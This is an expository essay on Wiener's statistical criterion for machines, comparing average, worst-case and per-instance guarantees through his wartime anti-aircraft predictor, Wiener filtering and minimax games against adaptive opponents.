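# Average performance or worst-case guarantees: Wiener's statistical criterion for judging machines

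## What did Wiener say a good machine is, and what is the alternative?

Wiener's statistical criterion judges machines that act on incoming signals, such as thermostats, autopilots and telephone receivers, by whether they perform satisfactorily overall on the inputs their designers expect. Common inputs therefore count for more than rare ones. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) stated the criterion in *Cybernetics* (1948), the book in which he named the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One alternative is a worst-case guarantee, which limits how badly the machine can do on any input in a stated set, however rare. Another is a per-instance guarantee, which covers one particular output and is given when the machine produces it. A machine can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

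Wiener wrote that people are "scarcely ever interested" in how an automatic machine performs on a single input. It has to work for a whole class of inputs, which to him meant "a statistically satisfactory performance" for the inputs that it is "statistically expected to receive". He says this at the end of the first chapter, after surveying the automatic machines of the 1940s, including steam-engine governors, thermostats, ship-steering gear, anti-aircraft fire control, oil-cracking stills and electronic computers. Each has something like sense organs, something that acts on the world, and a controlling part in between.

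Earlier in the book, Wiener explains why a single input is of so little interest. If a telegraph line only ever had to carry one message, the receiver would already know it, and nothing would need to be sent. A telegraph is useful because its messages vary, and an engineer can design one well only if they vary with some statistical regularity. Likewise, a device for predicting an aircraft's flight, Wiener's wartime project, would be trivial to build for one flight path that the designer knew in advance.

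### Newton's planets and Gibbs's gases

From this Wiener concluded that the theory of automatic machines belongs with the statistical mechanics of the American physicist Willard Gibbs rather than with Newton's mechanics. In Newton's mechanics, the positions and velocities of a set of bodies at one moment, together with the laws of force, determine where the bodies will be at any later moment. This works almost ideally for the solar system, which has few bodies, far apart, whose positions, velocities and masses astronomers know very well. It does not work for the atmosphere, because by Wiener's reckoning simultaneous readings from every weather station on earth would supply less than a billionth of the data the calculation needs, and infinitely many different atmospheres would fit those readings. A forecaster can at best give the probabilities of various outcomes, and even these become less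 reliable as the forecast reaches further ahead.

Gibbs's method starts from this kind of ignorance. It assigns a probability to each state the system might start in, then applies Newton's laws to all of them to get a probability for each possible later state. Such conclusions hold for "an overwhelming majority" of the possible systems, in Wiener's phrase, and may fail for a few. Wiener also applied the point to machines in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for general readers. No measurement is exact, so any prediction of a machine's motion is about a range of possible starting conditions.

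For a machine that handles signals, the incoming signal corresponds to the unknown starting state, while the machine itself may be wholly predictable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) explains that a fixed, deterministic machine learning model that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time, so chance comes in only through which inputs arrive. Wiener used the same idea in his definitions. In *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, he treated a time series, his term for a signal that unfolds in time, as a family of possible number sequences with a probability distribution over them, not a single sequence.

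The analogy with Gibbs only partly supports Wiener's criterion. Not knowing the next input is a good reason to judge a machine over a class of inputs, but it is not enough reason to judge by averages or majorities, since a designer can still ask for a limit on the error over every input that might come. Exceptions are also far more common in machines than in gases. The exceptional states of a litre of gas are so improbable that nobody will ever see one, whereas a machine that fails on 1% of its inputs fails about once in every hundred uses.

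An event with probability zero can still happen. Wiener explained this with a bullet the size of a mathematical point. The chance that it hits any particular spot on the target is zero, yet every shot that lands hits some spot. A proof that a machine works with probability one therefore doesn't rule out failure on some inputs, as a worst-case guarantee over the same set of inputs would.

### What the passage claims

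The passage is about "communication-engineering machines", though it looks like a rule for all machines when quoted alone. Wiener used the term for any machine whose main purpose is to reproduce a signal accurately rather than to save energy. That includes a motor that swings a gun turret on command, but not a bridge or a boiler. Wiener also lists computers, but they fit awkwardly because someone adding up accounts wants every sum to be right.

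Wiener was also describing a theory as much as making a demand on engineers. His remark about satisfactory performance is a step in explaining how automata relate to time. He argued that the machines must serve a class of inputs, so their theory is statistical, and so they share the one-way time of the weather and of living things. He was not answering anyone who wanted worst-case guarantees. Satisfactory performance "for a whole class of inputs" could mean satisfactory performance on every member of the class, but Wiener passed straight to the statistical sense with the words "and this means", and gave no reason there for preferring it.

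Wiener also did not say what "statistically satisfactory" requires. It may mean a good average or adequate results on a high proportion of inputs. His technical work suggests a good average. His prediction theory minimises the mean square error, the average of the squared difference between the output and the correct value. A later chapter of *Cybernetics*, which Liu quotes in *Cybernetic artificial intelligence* (2023), describes "statistically averaging over the set of all inputs" to a device, using statistics from a study of its past inputs. The Gibbsian language of overwhelming majorities, however, suggests adequate results on a high proportion of inputs. Elsewhere in the book, Wiener left the measure of merit open and named mean square error, mean absolute error and maximum error as possibilities. In the preface to the second edition, he called mean square error the simplest criterion,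 though "by no means the only usable one".

If a machine's average error is low, large errors must be rare. By Markov's inequality, if the size of the error averages $R$, the share of inputs with an error of $t$ or more is at most $R/t$. But large errors can be rare without the average being low. A machine may be adequate on 99% of its inputs and still have a high average error if its errors on the remaining 1% are large enough.

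### The standards in symbols

Write $x$ for an input, $f(x)$ for the machine's output and $g(x)$ for the correct output. The input distribution $P$ records how often each possible input occurs where the machine is in use:

$$P(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_x P(x) = 1$$

The loss is a number for how bad the output is on one input. The plainest choice is the size of the error:

$$L(x) = |f(x) - g(x)|$$

The expected loss, or risk, is the loss averaged over the input distribution:

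$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,L(x)$$

A machine meets Wiener's criterion if its $R$ is satisfactory, and the formula covers both readings of "statistically satisfactory". If the phrase means a good average, $L$ is the size of the error or its square. If it means a high proportion of adequate results, $L$ is 1 when the output is inadequate and 0 when it is adequate, so $R$ is the probability of failure.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) gives the second reading a modern form, for models that generate their output one symbol at a time. For each test input $i$ the method computes a certified lower bound $p_i$ on the probability that the model succeeds. It then counts the share of the $n$ test inputs whose bound reaches a chosen threshold $\theta$:

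$$\hat{\mu}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[p_i \ge \theta]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each $p_i$ may be too low but never too high, so the same is true of the share. The share is still an average over inputs, even if the bound for each input is firm.

A worst-case guarantee is a bound $B$ on the loss for every input in a stated set $S$:

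$$L(x) \le B \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

This formula is appealing largely because it does not include the input distribution. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that for complex systems such as autonomous driving, nobody can characterise that distribution perfectly, so a measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. A worst-case guarantee requires specifying $S$ instead, but if the loss never exceeds $B$ on $S$, the expected loss cannot exceed $B$ under any distribution over $S$. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses a relation of this kind. Its proofs divide a model's $64^4$ possible inputs, nearly 17 million, into groups and bound the model's performance on each group, which gives a bound for any distribution over those inputs.

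The average lets us infer much less about a single input. No term $P(x)L(x)$ in the sum can be larger than the whole sum, so knowing $R$ implies only that $L(x) \le R/P(x)$, a bound that gets weaker as the input gets rarer.

Worst-case guarantees also have conditions. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives proofs about small networks that work with language models and answer questions about people from a list of statements. None of the 23 networks that learned the task ever answers yes when the right answer is no. All 23 also answer every question correctly, however long the list, if the statements contain no cycle and the question concerns two different people. Another network was right on all 3,000 random lists when the researchers let it run until it settled. The proof procedure still rejected it, because in use the answer comes from an earlier stage of the run, when the network is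 wrong on chains of four or more statements. More random lists would not have exposed the fault, because the test let the network run for longer than it does in use. The proofs also don't cover how well the language model reads the network's inputs, which still has to be measured.

A per-instance guarantee attaches a bound $b$ to the one input $x_0$ that has just arrived:

$$L(x_0) \le b$$

Self-proving models are an example. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a fixed procedure, the verifier, that interactively checks each answer the trained model produces. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions these models alongside a related statistical approach, which aims to prove that a model is "probably approximately correct" for a given distribution of samples. If the verifier accepts an answer, the user knows that this particular answer is correct, up to the verifier's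 chance of error, which the statistical proof alone cannot show. But the user still doesn't know how often the model will get an answer accepted, because that frequency, like the statistical proof, depends on the input distribution.

### Machine A and machine B

Suppose machine A errs by 1 on every input, while machine B makes no error on 99% of inputs and errs by 50 on the other 1%.

| Measure | Machine A | Machine B |
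|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 |
| Mean square error | 1 | 0.01 × 50² = 25 |
| Largest error | 1 | 50 |

B has the lower mean absolute error, but A has the lower mean square error and the lower worst-case error. Both means are averages over the same input distribution, yet they rank the machines differently, so the choice of loss matters here as much as the choice between average and worst case. A small increase in the exponent is enough to reverse the ranking. If we raise the errors to a power $p$ before averaging, A scores 1 and B scores $0.01 \times 50^p$, which is more than 1 once $p$ exceeds about 1.18.

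Counting adequate results does not settle the matter either, because someone has to choose the tolerance. If it is half a unit, B is adequate 99% of the time and A never is. If it is two units, A is always adequate and B is still adequate only 99% of the time. The comparison also depends on how often the bad inputs occur. B leads on mean absolute error only if they make up less than 2% of all inputs, and it would lead on mean square error only if they made up less than 0.04%.

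The choice of loss should depend on the consequences of an error in use. In O'Reilly's interview *Machine learning in the wild*, the Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht says that an outlier from an image search is often just funny, while one bad decision by a self-driving car can seriously injure someone. Mean absolute error may therefore be a fair measure for the image search, and B the better machine, but an average for the car is worth using only if the loss rises steeply with the harm.

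Judging machines by their largest error alone sometimes gives no way to choose between them. In one of the main signal models in *Cybernetics*, the error of even the best possible predictor follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so no error is too large to occur. The largest possible error is therefore infinite for every predictor, and minimax, the rule of choosing the design whose largest possible loss is smallest, would rank them all equal.

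## How is a machine made best on average, and how did Wiener's own do?

Wiener came to his criterion through gunnery. By 1940 aircraft flew so fast, compared with anti-aircraft shells, that a gunner who aimed straight at a plane was bound to miss. The historian Peter Galison explains in Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003) that a shell could take 20 seconds to arrive. An aircraft flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than a mile in that time, so the gunner needed a prediction of where it would be when the shell got there.

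The simplest rule for predicting an aircraft's path extends its present course in a straight line. Wiener thought this rule had much to recommend it, since a pilot who twists and turns takes longer to complete the mission and spends longer in danger. But once the first shell bursts, the pilot will probably start to dodge. Wiener thought even dodging might be partly predictable. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out and may break up the aircraft, the controls take time to change its path, and a pilot under fire is likely to fall back on trained habits.

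From December 1940, the National Defense Research Committee, which directed much of the United States' wartime research, paid Wiener to work on prediction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He hired the electrical engineer Julian Bigelow and reported to the mathematician Warren Weaver, according to Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), a history of control engineering up to 1945.

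### Accuracy against overshoot

Wiener first looked for circuits that approximated perfect prediction. Shifting a signal forward in time is mathematically simple, but no stable circuit can do it exactly. He tested his circuits on MIT's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer, using paths made of straight segments. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), his final report on the project, states that a circuit that predicted well along a straight stretch overshot enormously when the path turned a corner. The overshoot grew exponentially with the number of stages in the circuit. A circuit with only a few stages was steadier but predicted poorly.

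The straight-line rule already has this fault in a mild form. It takes the present position and adds the present velocity multiplied by the lead, which is how far ahead the prediction looks. Suppose the measured position wobbles, because of bumpy air or an unsteady hand on the tracking telescope. For a wobble of period $T$ and a lead of $\lambda$, the rule multiplies the size of the wobble by

$$\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{2\pi\lambda}{T}\right)^2}$$

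With a lead of 20 seconds, a one-yard wobble with a period of two seconds moves the predicted position by about 63 yards. A circuit that also uses changes in velocity follows smooth curves better but magnifies quick wobbles even more.

The better Wiener's apparatus worked on smooth curves, the more easily a small roughness set it swinging, and the longer it swung. In *Cybernetics*, he compared this conflict to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which measuring a particle's position more exactly leaves its momentum less certain. No setting was best for both smooth and rough paths, so the right choice depended on how often each kind occurred.

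This gives a reason for the statistical criterion, which the passage about "a whole class of inputs" does not, but the reason isn't conclusive. A designer who wanted a worst-case guarantee could have built for the roughest path that an aircraft can fly and accepted poorer predictions on all the others. Wiener chose to weigh errors by how often they would occur. He then had a single number to minimize, the mean square error, and could use the calculus of variations to do it. He thought this made engineering design, which people had generally considered an art, far more scientific.

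### The equations for the best predictor

Suppose an instrument gives a reading $x_n$ every second, measured from its long-run mean so that the readings average zero. Their autocorrelation at lag $k$ is the average product of two readings taken $k$ seconds apart:

$$R(k) = E[x_n\,x_{n-k}]$$

Here $E$ means the average. At lag zero, $R(0)$ is the average square of the signal, which engineers call its power and statisticians call its variance. If $R(k)$ is large and positive, a reading above the mean is usually followed $k$ seconds later by another above the mean, which a predictor can use.

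The definition assumes that $R(k)$ is the same whenever the measurements start. A signal is stationary, or in Wiener's term in statistical equilibrium, if shifting it in time leaves all its probabilities unchanged. Wiener showed that for a large class of stationary signals one long record is enough, because averages over time within the record almost certainly equal averages over all the records that might have occurred. Whether real flights are steady enough for this is, in Wiener's words, "a question of fact", and he wrote that the usefulness of any prediction method depends on it.

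A linear predictor estimates the reading $\nu$ seconds ahead by multiplying each of the last $N+1$ readings by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

$$\hat{x}_{n+\nu} = \sum_{k=0}^{N} w_k\,x_{n-k}$$

Its mean square error is the average of $(x_{n+\nu} - \hat{x}_{n+\nu})^2$. Multiplying out the square leaves nothing but averages of products of two readings, and each of these is a value of $R$:

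$$\text{MSE} = R(0) - 2\sum_k w_k R(\nu+k) + \sum_j\sum_k w_j w_k R(j-k)$$

As a function of the weights this is shaped like a bowl, so the lowest point is where the slope is zero in every direction. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight $w_m$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} w_k R(m-k) = R(m+\nu), \qquad m = 0, 1, \dots, N$$

The equations are linear, and there are as many of them as unknown weights, so a person with a desk calculator and enough time can solve them. *Wiener Filtering*, a chapter of MIT course notes (Oppenheim and Verghese, 2010), explains the equations another way. At the optimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every reading used in the prediction. If the error were correlated with a reading, a small change to that reading's weight would reduce the error.

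These equations depend on the signal only through its autocorrelation $R$. Two signals with the same autocorrelation get the same weights and the same mean square error, even if one has frequent small deviations and the other has rare large ones. A designer who minimises mean square error this way therefore learns nothing about how large the worst error might be.

The solution is also the best only among linear predictors. For signals that can be built linearly from purely random motion, including the Gaussian model of the last section, no other kind of predictor does better. Wiener wrote that for most other signals, some non-linear apparatus will predict better than every linear one.

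The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reached the theory first. In *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, Wiener wrote that he had started about a year after Kolmogorov's first paper and had worked independently. Kolmogorov had mainly asked how small the error of a linear prediction can be when readings are taken at separate instants. Wiener wanted a method that attains the smallest error for a continuously varying signal, in a form that engineers could turn into apparatus. The same approach solves the problem of filtering, or recovering a signal from noisy readings, and engineers call the solution the Wiener filter.

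### Two worked examples

Take a signal $y$ with power 4, and add noise $v$ with power 1. Suppose that neither has any correlation with the other, or with its own earlier values, so that past readings are no help. The reading is $x = y + v$, and the filter's only choice is the gain $a$ by which to multiply it. The error $ax - y$ has two parts, $(a-1)y$ from the signal and $av$ from the noise, so the mean square error is

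$$4(1-a)^2 + a^2$$

With a gain of 1, which leaves the reading as it is, the error is 1, the power of the noise. The minimum is at

$$a = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

where the error is $4 \times 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8$. The filter has reduced the mean square error by a fifth by shrinking every reading towards zero. When the signal and noise vary over time in their own ways, the same fraction, signal power over total power, applies separately at each frequency. Oppenheim and Verghese show that the filter then passes the frequencies at which the signal is strong and suppresses those at which noise dominates. This version uses later readings as well as earlier ones. A filter that must answer at once has a larger error, and Wiener noted that the error falls steadily the longer the filter can wait. A gunner cannot wait.

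The gain of 0.8 is best on average, but not for every signal. For a signal of value $y$, the filter's mean square error over the noise is $0.04y^2 + 0.64$, while the unfiltered reading's is always 1. The filter therefore does worse when the signal is larger than 3 in magnitude, which is one and a half times its typical size. If the signal is Gaussian, about 13% of its values are that large. At $y = 6$ the filter's error is 2.08, and it grows without limit as the signal gets larger. The filter still does better on average because the signals on which it does worse are uncommon.

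The second example is a prediction. Suppose the correlation between readings falls by a factor of 0.9 with each step, so that $R(k) = 0.9^{|k|}R(0)$. The equations for the weights then have a simple solution, in which the latest reading has weight $0.9^\nu$ and every earlier reading has weight zero. The correlation between the latest reading and the one to be predicted is also $0.9^\nu$. By the formula that Oppenheim and Verghese give, the error as a share of the variance is one minus the square of that correlation:

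$$\frac{\text{MSE}}{R(0)} = 1 - 0.9^{2\nu}$$

| Steps ahead | Weight on the latest reading | Error as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.985 |

A predictor that ignores the readings and always outputs the mean has a share of 1. The best predictor of its kind removes 81% of the mean square error one step ahead, but only about 1.5% twenty steps ahead. If a pilot's departures from a straight course lost their correlation at this rate every second, even the best predictor would be almost useless for aiming a gun whose shells took 20 seconds to arrive.

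An optimal filter may even recover nothing of the message. Oppenheim and Verghese describe a message that is multiplied by an unrelated random signal with mean zero before it reaches the receiver. The received signal is then uncorrelated with the message, so the Wiener filter's best estimate is zero at every moment. If the multiplier is always either 1 or −1, a receiver that squared the signal would recover the square of the message. Oppenheim and Verghese conclude that an optimal filter is not necessarily a good one, because the criterion and the constraints have to suit the task.

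### A moving light and two flights

Bigelow first tested the theory in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The operator's control set the second spot's speed instead of its position and gave the hand a false sense of the movement. Wiener explained that the task was deliberately too hard for the operator, which kept the errors statistically steady. A circuit whose constants came from the autocorrelation of earlier runs then predicted the operator's movements to a significant degree.

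In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow showed their predictor to Weaver and three colleagues. Mindell relates that one of them, George Stibitz of Bell Telephone Laboratories, operated it and recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". In his interview with Najafi, Galison says that Wiener never got it to predict more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one pilot did not help much in predicting another.

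Weaver's committee wanted evidence from real aircraft. Wiener and Bigelow toured military sites, and the Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina gave them records of two flights. Run 303 curved noticeably, and run 304 was much straighter. The trackers had measured only angles, so Wiener assumed that the aircraft kept a constant height. He took the aircraft's position at one-second intervals on run 303 and calculated the autocorrelation of its second-to-second movements. He then examined how the power of these movements was divided between slow and fast variation. The power dipped markedly at a period of about 13.5 seconds, which he took as the boundary between the aircraft's own slower motion and the faster tracking errors. He designed his predictor to follow the slow part. It predicted 20 seconds ahead, using the present position and a weighted sum of the last ten one-second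 movements.

He compared it with a much simpler rule, the memory-point method, which draws a straight line from the aircraft's position ten seconds ago through its position now and extends it for 20 seconds:

$$\hat{x}_{n+20} = x_n + 2(x_n - x_{n-10}) = 3x_n - 2x_{n-10}$$

A prediction counted as a hit if it came within 40 yards of where the aircraft then was. Wiener reported these results on December 1, 1942:

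| | Run 303 | Run 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower mean square error | Statistical predictor | Statistical predictor, slightly |
| Closer more often | Statistical predictor, 67% of the time | Memory point, 57% of the time |
| Hits, statistical predictor | 43 | 48 |
| Hits, memory point | 41 | 53 |

Run 303 was the easier test for Wiener's predictor, because the predictor's weights came from that same flight. It was closer than the memory point for 90 of the 134 predictions and considerably reduced the very large errors at the start of the run. But it scored only two more hits, which Wiener thought was "scarcely enough" to justify building new apparatus. On run 304 he used the weights from run 303, since a gunner facing a new aircraft would have to use weights from an earlier flight. The predictor still seemed to have the lower mean square error, which it was built to minimise, but it was closer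 less often than the memory point and scored five fewer hits. Over both runs, the predictor was closer 54% of the time, while the memory point scored 3% more hits.

These differences are too small to show which method was better. The sample is effectively small because predictions were made every second, so consecutive ones share nearly all their data, and a run of 134 predictions contains only about seven 20-second leads that do not overlap. Still, any advantage of the optimum predictor over a rule with two fixed weights was too small to matter, at least on these flights.

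Wiener drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that because the optimal method had gained so little, long-range fire was unlikely to improve much, and existing equipment was closer than he had expected to the best that "any imaginable apparatus" could do. That doesn't follow from the trial. His predictor was optimal only for mean square error and only among linear predictors that used ten seconds of the past, so another kind of predictor might have scored more hits. He suspected that poor tracking and the short past contributed to the small gain, but was convinced that the main cause was the chance of the aircraft changing its pattern of flight within the 20 seconds. He recommended that work on such predictors concentrate on quick production and ease of use, unless further checks turned out much better than he expected.

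The theory outlasted the gun predictor. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that anti-aircraft fire "did not justify" special apparatus for predicting curved flight, but that the government had used the principles to smooth data. Mindell describes Wiener's paper on the theory as a basis for post-war work on estimation and control.

### Hits and squared yards

Wiener knew before the trial results that he was minimising the wrong quantity. He wrote that the "fundamental goal" was the greatest number of effective hits. He did not pursue it directly because what counts as an effective hit is partly a matter of convention, and because a count changes in whole numbers, which makes it hard to optimise with calculus. He minimised the mean square distance instead because squares are always positive and easy to handle, though he admitted that this substitute had "serious faults".

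Let $d$ be the distance in yards between the predicted and actual positions. The two measures of loss are

$$L_{\text{square}} = d^2, \qquad L_{\text{hit}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 40 \\ 1 & \text{if } d > 40 \end{cases}$$

Wiener objected that squaring makes distinctions between large errors that do not matter. A shell that bursts more than 100 yards away is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet an error of a mile counts about 310 times as much as one of 100 yards. Squaring has the same fault for small errors. A method that reduces a 20-yard error to 15 yards lowers its mean square error by 44% but destroys no more aircraft, because both errors are well within the 40 yards that count as a hit. The square gives no special weight to the boundary between a hit and a miss, which is what matters. Reducing an error from 45 yards to 35 turns a miss into a hit and lowers the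 square by 800, while reducing a one-mile error by a single yard lowers it by 3,519.

When the committee's fire-control division, by then known as Division 7, circulated the report, it added a footnote calling Wiener's remark about misses "somewhat too strong" and citing calculations by S. L. Welch for the British 3.7-inch gun. In one case, with a wide scatter of bursts, about 19% of the rounds that did vital damage burst within 100 feet of the aircraft, and about 20% burst more than 400 feet (133 yards) away, well beyond the distance at which Wiener had considered shells wasted. The chance of damage evidently fell gradually with distance, so the 40-yard rule was only a rough substitute for what the gunners wanted. The footnote still does not justify using the squared error, which keeps rising long after a shell is too far away to do harm.

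The trial showed the first of these faults. Wiener wrote that a least-squares method is "dominated by its bad points". The early predictions on run 303 were much worse than its later ones, and much worse than any on run 304. A few large errors can decide the comparison, as they did against machine B. A predictor can therefore have a lower mean square error but score fewer hits, as Wiener's apparently did on run 304. He suspected that the bad early stretch had also affected the weights, since they came from the autocorrelation of the whole run. He planned to recalculate them from the later part of run 303 or from run 304.

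More generally, he proposed keeping a measure that the mathematics could handle and leaving out the parts of a flight that had no military importance. The result is still an average, but over inputs the designer has selected. The choice of inputs then matters as much as the choice of loss, and someone has to justify what is left out.

The problem is the choice of loss function more than the averaging. The share of predictions that miss by more than 40 yards is also an average over the input distribution, and by Wiener's account it is closer to what a gunner cares about. A worst-case guarantee would have been no better a guide, because every method in the trial missed badly at times, and cutting the largest miss from a mile to half a mile doesn't help a gunner.

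### From one flight to the next

"For a prediction method to justify itself," Wiener wrote, it must be "transferable to other courses" than those used to design it. In a letter to Weaver dated January 15, 1943, he reported a second comparison on the same two runs. The Bode method, named after an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, extended a line from a fixed point at the start of the run through the aircraft's present position. A modified version replaced the fixed point with the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier. The third method added a statistical correction to Bode's prediction for errors to either side of the course. Wiener calculated the correction from both runs together and no longer limited it to ten seconds of past data. Each run lasted about 165 seconds, and a prediction again counted as a hit if it fell within 40 yards.

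| Run | Bode, fixed point | Bode, ten seconds back | Bode with statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 hits | 22 hits | 23 hits |
| 304 | 35 hits | 55 hits | 49 hits |

The fixed point did badly on run 303 because the course curved, so a line from the start of the run soon pointed the wrong way. The statistical correction did much better, but the ten-second rule did about as well without statistics, scoring 77 hits over the two runs to the correction's 72. This time the correction had the advantage of being tested on the same two flights that supplied its statistics. The counts do not match those of December, when a ten-second memory point scored 41 hits on run 303, and Wiener did not explain the difference, so it is safer to read the two tables separately than to add them together.

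Wiener also found it easy to devise statistical methods that slightly increased the hits on run 303 or on run 304, but not on both at once. Each flight had its own regularities, and a method that exploited them was fitted to that flight alone. A gunner needs a method that performs well on average against future aircraft, but a designer can only estimate that average from past flights. Wiener told Weaver that two runs under similar conditions with a similar aircraft were not enough. A sound design would need tens of courses and probably hundreds. He would not recommend using wartime resources to collect them, because any great improvement would come too late to affect the war, but he urged the armed services to include the study in their long-term programme. Engineers later developed filters that allow for possible errors in the measured autocorrelation.

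Wiener left out some kinds of flight altogether. When Weaver asked him which curved paths were worth predicting, he answered that wide, sweeping turns were so rare in combat that equipment to handle them was scarcely worthwhile. His answer applies the statistical criterion, which gives a rare input little weight even though the machine will fail on it. The most promising case was an aircraft whose pilot was trying to fly straight, because bumpy air and small drifts still carried it well away from its predicted position, and any reduction in that error would save ammunition.

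He rejected deliberate evasion for a different reason. It might be common, but at 10,000 feet or more an evading aircraft's path curved too much while the shell was in the air for any effective prediction. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener compared a pilot with complete freedom to manoeuvre to a good poker player, against whom the gunner's chances would be poor. Division 7's preface to Wiener's report raised a related difficulty. If engineers built a deadly enough defence against aircraft on straight courses, enemy pilots would have to stop flying straight, and the engineers' averages would no longer describe the flights that the guns had to meet.

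## Should a machine be built for an average opponent or a perfect one?

A pilot who stops flying straight because the guns have become accurate poses a different problem from bumpy air, which may be hard to predict but does not respond to the gunner. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described the difference as one between two devils. The Augustinian devil is plain disorder, named after St Augustine, for whom evil was a lack of good and not a power of its own. It may take all our effort to understand, but it does not change once we have understood it. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion in which good and evil fight as equals, is an opponent that means to win, bluffs, and changes its policy when we begin to work it out.

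Wiener put nature in the Augustinian class and quoted Einstein: "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." A physicist can take as long as an experiment needs, without fear that nature will discover the method and change its laws. Physicists' success can therefore depend on their best moments, while chess players' success depends more on their worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. Wiener admitted that carelessness at critical moments had continually spoiled his own chess.

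An average over past inputs suits the Augustinian devil. If the inputs do not react to the machine, using it does not change their frequencies, and a long enough record is a fair guide to future inputs. An opponent, however, can study the same averages. If a machine handles a rare input badly because the input is rare, an opponent who finds this out can supply that input every time. Attackers do this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model fail.

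The problem can arise without malice. Wiener noted that a germ may mutate just as medicine seems to have conquered it, as if it meant to send the doctors back to where they started. The germ has no plan, but the treatment has changed which germs survive, so the old averages no longer hold. A designer can also treat a scheming opponent as mere disorder. Wiener did this in his own predictor, which modeled the pilot and aircraft as one machine with feedback, as Galison explains in Najafi and Galison. The predictor could not allow for a pilot who feints left in order to go right.

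### A gunner and a pilot

Suppose a pilot must turn left or right while a shell is in the air, and the gunner must pick a side before seeing the turn. A correct guess hits and a wrong one misses. On past flights the pilot turned left 70% of the time. If the habit continues, the gunner should always aim left, which hits 70% of the time. Aiming left only 70% of the time, to match the record, would hit $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time. But if the pilot learns that the gunner always aims left, the pilot can always turn right, and every shot will miss.

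Let $p$ be the probability that the gunner aims left and $q$ the probability that the pilot turns left. The chance of a hit is

$$H(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The chance of a hit is $p$ if the pilot turns left and $1-p$ if the pilot turns right. A pilot who knows $p$ will turn whichever way makes a hit less likely, so the gunner can count only on the smaller of the two chances. The smaller chance is largest when $p$ is one half, and the chance of a hit is then 50% whatever the pilot does. The pilot can likewise hold the chance of a hit to 50%, whatever the gunner does, by turning each way half the time.

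The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way, in any game where two players have finitely many options and one player's gain is the other's loss. For the gunner and the pilot, his minimax theorem states that

$$\max_p \min_q H(p,q) = \min_q \max_p H(p,q)$$

The left side is the most the gunner can secure against a pilot who knows $p$. The right side is the least the pilot can concede to a gunner who knows $q$. The theorem depends on random choice. If the gunner had to commit to one side and the pilot knew which, the gunner would never hit, and if the pilot had to commit and the gunner knew, the gunner would never miss. Once both choose at random, knowing the other's probabilities doesn't help either of them, as long as neither can foresee the other's next draw. Bluffing in poker works on the same principle. In von Neumann's account, which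 Wiener repeats, players bluff partly so that their opponents can't safely assume they never do.

The best mixture need not be even. Suppose the gun is worse on the right, so that a correct guess there hits only half the time. If the gunner aims left with probability $p$, his chance of a hit is $p$ against a left turn and $0.5(1-p)$ against a right turn. These are equal when $p$ is one third, which guarantees a hit rate of one third. The gunner should therefore aim right twice as often as left. If he aimed right less often than that, the pilot could lower his risk by always turning right.

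These guarantees hold for every policy the pilot might follow, but only on average over the gunner's random choices, so any single shot may miss. A minimax design of this kind combines the two standards by taking the worst case over the opponent's policies and the average over the machine's random choices.

In the original game, if the pilot never changes, the even mixture gets 20 fewer hits in every 100 than always aiming left. Whether the mixture is worth that loss depends on how likely the pilot is to find out the gunner's policy. If the chance is $s$, always aiming left hits $0.7(1-s)$ of the time on average, which beats the mixture's 50% as long as $s$ is below about 29%. The gunner can also compromise by aiming left 60% of the time, which hits 54% of the time if the pilot's habit continues and still 40% if the pilot knows the policy and exploits it.

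### Nature as the opponent

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, applied von Neumann's theory to statistics. An experimenter chooses a decision rule $\delta$, which assigns a conclusion to each possible set of data. The data come from an unknown distribution $F$, and the risk $r(F,\delta)$ is the expected loss of the rule when $F$ is the true one. If the experimenter knew how probable each $F$ was, the best rule would be the one with the lowest average risk, which statisticians call a Bayes solution. Wald thought that in many problems such probabilities do not exist, or that the experimenter does not know them. The minimax rule then seemed to him generally reasonable:

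$$\text{choose } \delta \text{ to minimise } \max_F r(F,\delta)$$

In the language of games, nature chooses the distribution $F$ and the experimenter chooses $\delta$. Wald conceded that nature can hardly be said to want a high risk, but since nature's choice is unknown, he found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. The worst case here is the distribution with the highest risk, and that risk is still an average loss.

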